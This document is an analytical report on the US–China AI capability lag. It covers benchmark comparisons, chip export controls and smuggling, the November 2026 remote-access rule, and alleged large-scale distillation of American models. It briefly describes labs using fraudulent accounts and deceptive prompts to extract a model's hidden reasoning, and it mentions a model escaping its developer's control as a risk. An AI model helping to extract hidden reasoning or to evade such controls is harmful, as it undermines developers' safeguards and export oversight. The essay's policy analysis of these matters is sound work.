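| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 |

### Where the figures mislead

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. All firms have a reason to do this, but those that are behind seem to gain more from it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. CAISI's results in software engineering fit this pattern. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six or seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but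 by 34 to 36 points on the private PortBench. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro's widest gap, 39 points, was on a public set of hacking challenges.

Unreleased models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, and selected organisations got it on 7 April. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only on 9 June. Dating that level of ability from the public release therefore leaves out three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese firms presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American firms test theirs for longer before release, which might add a month to the true gap.

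A model's lag in a particular field can also differ from its overall lag. K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, which is useful for AI research, even though it was months behind overall. For a regime meant to reduce the risk from biological weapons or automated research, the lag in those fields matters more than any average, but there is much less public evidence on them than on programming or hacking.

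Running costs complicate the comparison because most indexes record only whether a model can do a task. In September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money, so the index may understate what its users can do. But a low price per word does not help much if the model needs more words per task. When CAISI measured the whole cost of tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. Cost matters most when a country wants to run millions of copies, and its ability to do that depends on its chips.

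CAISI's figures may overstate the gap for misuse. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the public gets the safeguarded versions, which refuse some of the same requests.

CAISI's findings call for some caution because it is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American models looking better. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. But by May 2026, CAISI was reporting that V4 Pro cost less than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, which is not what one would expect if its evaluations were promotional. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had lost a leader after four days and had stopped publishing findings on censorship in Chinese models.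 Neither complaint concerns the capability scores, and CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch's long-run average of seven months.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap is clearly smaller than it was in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4. It is less clear whether the gap has kept shrinking since then.

The evidence that the gap is steadily narrowing comes mainly from the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that, on this index, the open-weight lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. The ten-month starting figure is debatable, though. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on tests from their own era, because a fixed set of benchmarks is too hard for the early models or too easy for the later ones. On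 those tests, V3 matched GPT-4o, which was only about seven months old.

Other measures show the gap narrowing and then widening again. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes open and closed models as roughly level in user votes for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 moved ahead. Epoch's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

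Extrapolating the headline index has already produced one bad forecast. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* showed that the index's trend implied parity on that date, but also that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model's lag was 93 days.

Hacking is the main exception. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The shrinking gap matters more than the overall trend because hacking is one of the abilities a regime would most want to keep from spreading.

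The evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories match a leading American model three to eight months after its public release. The lag is somewhat longer if counted from when the American developer first had the model. It depends largely on chips and on what Chinese laboratories learn from the leaders. Premise 1 is right if "soon" means within a year. China has not caught up, but the evidence does not support counting on a two-year American lead.

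### Months in a faster race

A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. How much more the leaders can do also depends on the speed of progress.

METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these data and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. At that pace, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the closed models' doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. Amodei thinks progress has accelerated since the summer, and if he is right, a constant lag in months would mean a growing gap in ability.

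Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can complete doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If those rates held, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that projection.

Lag is usually measured by how long ago the leading models first had the abilities that Chinese models have now. A regime needs to know how long Chinese models will take to reach the leaders' current abilities, which can be a different length of time when progress accelerates. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's overall ability in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, or in about nine months if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own faster trend. The usual measure gave a lag of about five months at the time. The projected lag was longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump.

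That forecast concerns general ability, but GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A regime that planned its defences against hacking around the average lag could be unprepared for an ability that spreads faster.

Whether the lag in months or the gap in ability matters more depends on the danger. People who maintain hospital systems need time to install software fixes, and a five-month lag gives them five months however fast the models improve. But if the fear is that China could overpower the United States, or the reverse, the gap in ability matters more. Faster progress can widen that gap even if the lag in months stays the same.

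## What chips and data centres China can get

Premise 2 is that the members of a regime cannot stop Chinese laboratories from outside. Their best chance of doing so is to restrict hardware, because the United States and a few of its allies control the hardest steps in making AI chips. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Four years later, China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its laboratories have stayed within three to eight months of the leaders.

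### Who controls each step

American firms, above all Nvidia, lead in designing AI chips. China's Huawei also designs capable ones, the Ascend series, and outsiders can do little to prevent this. Huawei's difficulty is getting them manufactured.

SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Huawei can make up some of the difference by using larger dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) or by joining several in one package. But larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so the factory has to scrap more of them.

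SMIC lags because export controls keep the Dutch firm ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China. These machines use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Without them, SMIC has to print each fine layer in several passes on an older type of machine, which is slower, costlier and riskier. Epoch does not expect a Chinese substitute until after 2030.

Memory is currently the tightest constraint. An AI chip's computing power is wasted if it can't fetch numbers as fast as it can multiply them, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the computing dies. HBM rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.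 China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, had very little HBM to sell at the start of 2026, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

The decisive steps in making advanced chips therefore take place in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. IFP, an American think tank, blames American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment for Chinese firms' failure to produce AI chips at scale. The United States can restrict part of China's supply alone, because it claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology anywhere in the world, and TSMC complies. It needs Dutch and South Korean cooperation for the rest. Of the four governments, only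 the Dutch signed the Paris Call.

### How much compute China has

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same computing power on paper. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips that year equal about 23 million. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

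Huawei's published plans would not close the gap with Nvidia this decade. Huawei intends to stack layers of computing silicon from 2030, which would partly make up for SMIC's coarser printing, but Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Estimates of China's share of world compute run from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives October 2026 figures showing that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent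 abroad, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million) out of about 20 million worldwide.

Large training runs also need many chips in one place. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch.

### The ways round the controls

China gets some of its foreign chips legally. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction that July, and then Beijing restricted imports itself. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful chip it had approved for China.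 The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the terms in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

That cap is generous, but H200 shipments stalled while Beijing promoted domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Permitted sales could become China's largest source of compute or stop completely, depending on decisions in Washington and Beijing.

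Smuggling has probably brought in more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch made two estimates. For the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000, and scaled the total up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic. This gave about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about trade that nobody has observed, and the combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the largest case in the data, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion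 worth of Nvidia chips.

More recent evidence points to the upper part of that range. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough power for about a million H100s, each of which draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

They also compared trade statistics and found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap exists because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Not all of these servers contain AI chips, but those traded through Malaysia and Indonesia work out at $350,000 to $450,000 each, and few servers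 without AI chips are that expensive. They estimate that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions as one of three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

Huawei has benefited most from stockpiles. Analysts who took apart its best chip of 2025 found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei still relies on such parts. In Epoch's breakdown of its 1.5 million chips for 2026, half use a slower, more ordinary type of memory. Another 430,000 depend on the last of the stockpiled Samsung memory and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM from Chinese factories. Epoch assumes that the stockpile will run out this year and so will not supply any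 chips in 2027.

Until November, the simplest way round the controls was to rent chips abroad. The rules restricted where a chip could go, but a company in Beijing could generally use one in Malaysia over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers use. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that about two million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million includes rented ones. The difference suggests that Chinese firms rent something like 800,000, but the two counts use different methods and each is uncertain by more than that.

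Renting matters most to laboratories that want Nvidia's best chips for training. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

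### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new American rule is meant to stop firms from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

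The rule treats compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or roughly four racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A small company can still rent what it needs below that threshold, but 750 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so a laboratory can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several sites.

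Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect because their chips are already in place. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there have ended up in China before. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

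Suppliers responded quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report cited by Nanos and colleagues, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also applies only to sellers who know what the chips are for, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to rent through a front company.

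The best evidence of what the rule might achieve comes from the laboratories. Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expects to need at least a year per model if it has no overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. It was already late, partly because American firms had become better at blocking distillation, and one source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

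Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed people and describes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. The effect of longer gaps between releases on the capability lag would also depend on how much progress each release brought. If each still brought six months' worth, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. If each brought a full year's worth, its models would be as close to the frontier at launch as they are now, and the lag would grow by about three months on average, only because users waited longer for the next model. A laboratory with fewer chips would probably end up between these two cases.

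### Why a shortage delays without stopping

The main objection to relying on hardware is that reaching any fixed level of ability takes less compute over time, as developers find better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient designs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given test score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement falls by about two-thirds in a year and by seven-eighths in two.

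If a leading laboratory reaches a dangerous ability with a certain amount of compute, an outsider with only 1/k as much has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of k. If the requirement halves every 8 months, this takes 8 × log₂ k months. If the outsider's compute also doubles every year, the wait falls to about 4.8 × log₂ k months.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the outsider's | Wait if the outsider's compute stays constant | Wait if it doubles every year |
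|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 3.5 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 9 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 25 | 37 months | 22 months |

Parrack estimates the American advantage at 3.5 times for a leading laboratory and nine times for the country as a whole. These estimates correspond to the middle rows.

Controls on hardware alone can delay China in gaining an ability but can't prevent it permanently. The delay grows slowly, since each further halving of the outsider's compute adds another eight months, or five if its supply is growing. Smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of the compute inside China. If stopping all smuggling cut a laboratory's compute by the same share, it would add about five months to the delay, or three if the laboratory's supply is growing. That is a modest gain from very difficult enforcement, though five months would more than double the lag that Raschka found for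 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If China's chip supply grows faster than the leaders', controls also have to keep tightening to hold the lag where it is. So far China's supply has not grown faster. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is larger than the whole world's stock at the time of ChinaTalk's estimate, so the chips that Chinese firms smuggled or stockpiled two years ago help them less each year in keeping up with the leaders. Those chips are just as useful as before for reaching a fixed level of ability, which is what matters for a danger such as help with a biological weapon.

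The actual lag of three to eight months is shorter than the nine to 14 months that the table gives for Parrack's ratio between laboratories. Part of the reason may be that Chinese firms put a larger share of their chips into one flagship model. Counting the lag from public release also hides part of the American lead. Methods may be improving faster than they did before 2023, which would shorten every wait in the table. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every five months, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute would be only nine months behind even if its supply never grew.

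The table also assumes that the outsider gets each improvement in method as soon as the leader does. Finding these improvements takes many experiments, which need chips, so a laboratory that had to make every discovery itself would be delayed much longer. Chinese laboratories don't have to, because they can read published research and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Restricting chips would therefore delay them more if the regime also closed those channels.

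Beijing could also shorten the wait by pooling chips. Two or three million H100-equivalents are spread among many companies, but a single frontier training run needs only tens of thousands, so a national project could probably assemble enough for one run by taking them from other users. It would be harder to find enough chips for the experiments that come before the run, or to do all of this several times a year.

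### One strong model or millions of copies

A developer trains a model once, but running it takes compute for as long as anyone uses it, and each additional copy needs its own share. The number of copies a country can run is therefore proportional to its compute. If, for illustration, one copy of a model occupied one H100-equivalent, Huawei's entire 2026 output could run 880,000 copies at once and Nvidia's could run 23 million. Better methods reduce the compute each copy needs, but they help both sides, so waiting does not shrink the ratio between them. Waiting does reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed ability.

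The chip shortage already affects Chinese firms in both training and running models. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek served most of its output from Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Half of Huawei's planned output for 2026 is a version of the Ascend 950 suited only to the stage of running a model in which it processes a user's input. That stage depends less on fast memory, which Huawei is short of.

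Smuggled chips have probably mattered more for training models than for running them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, making up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6% of the capacity for running models. The ranges are very wide, at 1% to 40% for training and 1% to 30% for running.

Limits on hardware therefore protect better against dangers that need many copies of a model than against those that need only one. A single copy could escape its developer's control, and a published model could help terrorists who run it on chips outside China. In those cases, the controls mainly delay the model's development. A cyber campaign against thousands of targets at once needs many copies, and so would an attempt to overpower another country with AI.

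A shortage of chips would also limit China's automated research. If much of the leaders' recent acceleration comes from AI systems that help build their successors, a Chinese laboratory that matched the best American model would still have far fewer copies to work on the next one. The shortage would therefore continue to slow its progress after it caught up.

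## What outside laboratories learn from the leaders

Chinese laboratories can learn from the leaders by reading their research, training on their models' outputs, using their products, and hiring people who have worked for them. Some secrets are also stolen. How much Chinese laboratories rely on these sources matters beyond chip policy, because it determines whether they would keep the same pace if the leaders slowed down, as the futility claim assumes.

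### Research and products

Laboratories often benefit most from simply learning that a rival's breakthrough is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

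Copying still takes time and money. A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if copying another laboratory's methods were enough.

The leaders' products also help Chinese engineers directly. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests on and hide their origin. According to American agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and check its own software. That speeds up research even if nobody trains a model on Claude's output.

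### What distillation gives a student model

To distil a model, a laboratory sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers fragment by fragment, much as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. Firms routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

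In *How distillation is used today*, the independent researcher natolambert says that such a set usually has around a million prompts and that writing good prompts is often the hardest part. The answers give the student model a pattern of reasoning to start from, which helps most when a laboratory enters a field where the leaders are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

After distillation, the laboratory still has to generate and filter more data and train the student model with extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation does not supply the practice tasks for reinforcement learning or the systems to run them. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher, and teams with fully open training recipes have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers.

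DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers to test how much of R1's ability they would gain. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
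| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. A student can look much closer to its teacher on one test than on another, which is a further reason not to measure the lag with a single benchmark.

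Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute. It calls the evidence patchy, since some of it concerns savings in data or model size rather than compute. Distillation requires little text. About four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

R1 is easy to distil, though, because it shows its reasoning in full. Some American companies hide their models' reasoning, partly to prevent copying, as Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025. A Chinese laboratory that distils those models has to extract the reasoning with deceptive prompts or do without it.

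### What American companies and agencies allege

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek had accessed OpenAI's models through third-party services that disguised the source of the requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce the kind of training data that companies try to hide. They also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected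 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators in June, accusing Alibaba's operators of using almost 25,000 accounts to extract the responses. In September, Anthropic published much higher figures for several firms, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* collected. All the figures in this table are Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges with Claude.

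| Firm | Disclosed in February or June 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April–5 June) | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

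DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February total. Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

The US government repeated the accusation in April, when Kratsios circulated a White House memo. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The strongest accusation came on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named StepFun and every firm in the table except Xiaomi. They called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

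### Replies and doubts

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry disputed the word "attack" more than the facts, and did not address the fraudulent accounts.

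None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state-run Global Times in June. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

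Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these firms and campaigns for tighter export controls. SCSP, a Washington think tank that shares the concern about distillation, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts also don't show how much of the material went into training. Anthropic says that one reseller's network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so separating the two takes judgement.

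The agencies' advisory contains an error that should lower confidence in its details. It states that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Both also came out months after DeepSeek first released V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025, although it updated V3 and R1 during 2025.

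The claim about Kimi K3 is doubtful too. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July, so the public had had access to it for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have collected answers in that time, but the refinement that follows normally takes months, and natolambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model. He also thinks DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader involved too few samples to matter much. Moonshot may still have distilled older Claude models.

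Chinese laboratories very probably distil American models on a large scale, as alleged, but the claim that distillation is the core of what they do is much less certain.

### Theft, and people who change jobs

Distillation breaks a contract, but whether it is illegal is less clear. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "systematic industrial espionage" and asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal. Espionage in the ordinary sense, in which someone takes secret files, is separate and has a much shorter public record.

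The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a private account while setting up his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The material concerned the chips and software that let Google run thousands of processors as one machine. It did not include a model's weights, and the case did not involve any of the leading Chinese laboratories. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The company believed he was a private individual and had not reached the systems that hold its models.

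It is still conjecture that a Chinese laboratory has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. The agencies had good reason to mention such a theft in September, but they describe only campaigns that queried models through their public interfaces. Parrack's warning that American laboratories could not keep out a determined state is about what may happen. Anyone who stole the weights would also get the model's hidden reasoning.

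People also take know-how with them when they move, and some senior figures in Chinese AI have trained or worked in the United States. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. A single such hire can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which expensive experiments failed.

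Most of DeepSeek's researchers, however, seem to have trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any experience at an American institution. China's research community is also large enough to train its own experts. EconoTimes cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In its sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

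More AI researchers probably move from China to the United States than the other way. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and suggests that pay is part of the reason. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. A regime that discouraged its members' researchers from moving to China would therefore prevent relatively few moves, although strict rules at home might give more researchers a reason to leave.

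### Why dependence changes the futility argument

Follower dependence is the share of an outside laboratory's progress that comes from what the leaders publish, sell or leak. If it were 100%, Chinese laboratories could advance only after the leaders did. A slowdown in California would slow them a few months later, and a leader that kept its discoveries secret would widen its lead. If it were zero, Chinese laboratories would progress at the same speed whatever the leaders did. Each month that the leaders paused would shorten their lead by a month, and keeping discoveries secret would not slow the Chinese laboratories.

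People who worry about China often describe its laboratories as copyists, yet predict that they would overtake an America that slowed down. In *America First*, mtslive points out the tension between these views and speculates that slowing American AI development alone might slow progress globally, without a treaty. It also matters whether the leaders slow their research or only their releases, because a company that kept its best models private could preserve its lead while preventing followers from learning from those models.

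This argument has two limits. Followers do not stop as soon as the leaders do, because they can still learn from everything the leaders have already released. They may also depend on the leaders less after a slowdown than they do today, because firms use whichever method is cheapest. According to Anthropic, a former ByteDance researcher said that Chinese laboratories distil to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. If American models stopped improving or became harder to query, those laboratories could make that investment.

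### How large the dependence is

Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but was nowhere near ten times as capable. The two smaller firms could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour the poorer side by much, because richer laboratories can run more experiments and can copy in return. Only distillation clearly favours the follower, and Epoch AI thinks it makes the gap several times smaller without closing it.

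That implies considerable dependence on the leading laboratories. Suppose that distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs to a third, and that the requirement otherwise halves every eight months. Losing distillation would then set the laboratory back by about 13 months if its compute stayed constant, or eight if its compute doubled every year. Added to the present lag of three to eight months, the total lag would be roughly one to two years. Anthropic estimates that closing off both distillation and illicit access to chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. However, the threefold figure is only a guess at what "several times" means, and the calculation assumes that the laboratory finds no substitute for distillation.

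Some evidence points to a smaller effect. Chinese laboratories have produced important methods of their own. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts. According to mtslive, several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered have become central to American models. Amodei, who has little reason to praise DeepSeek, told ChinaTalk that its early models contained important innovations.

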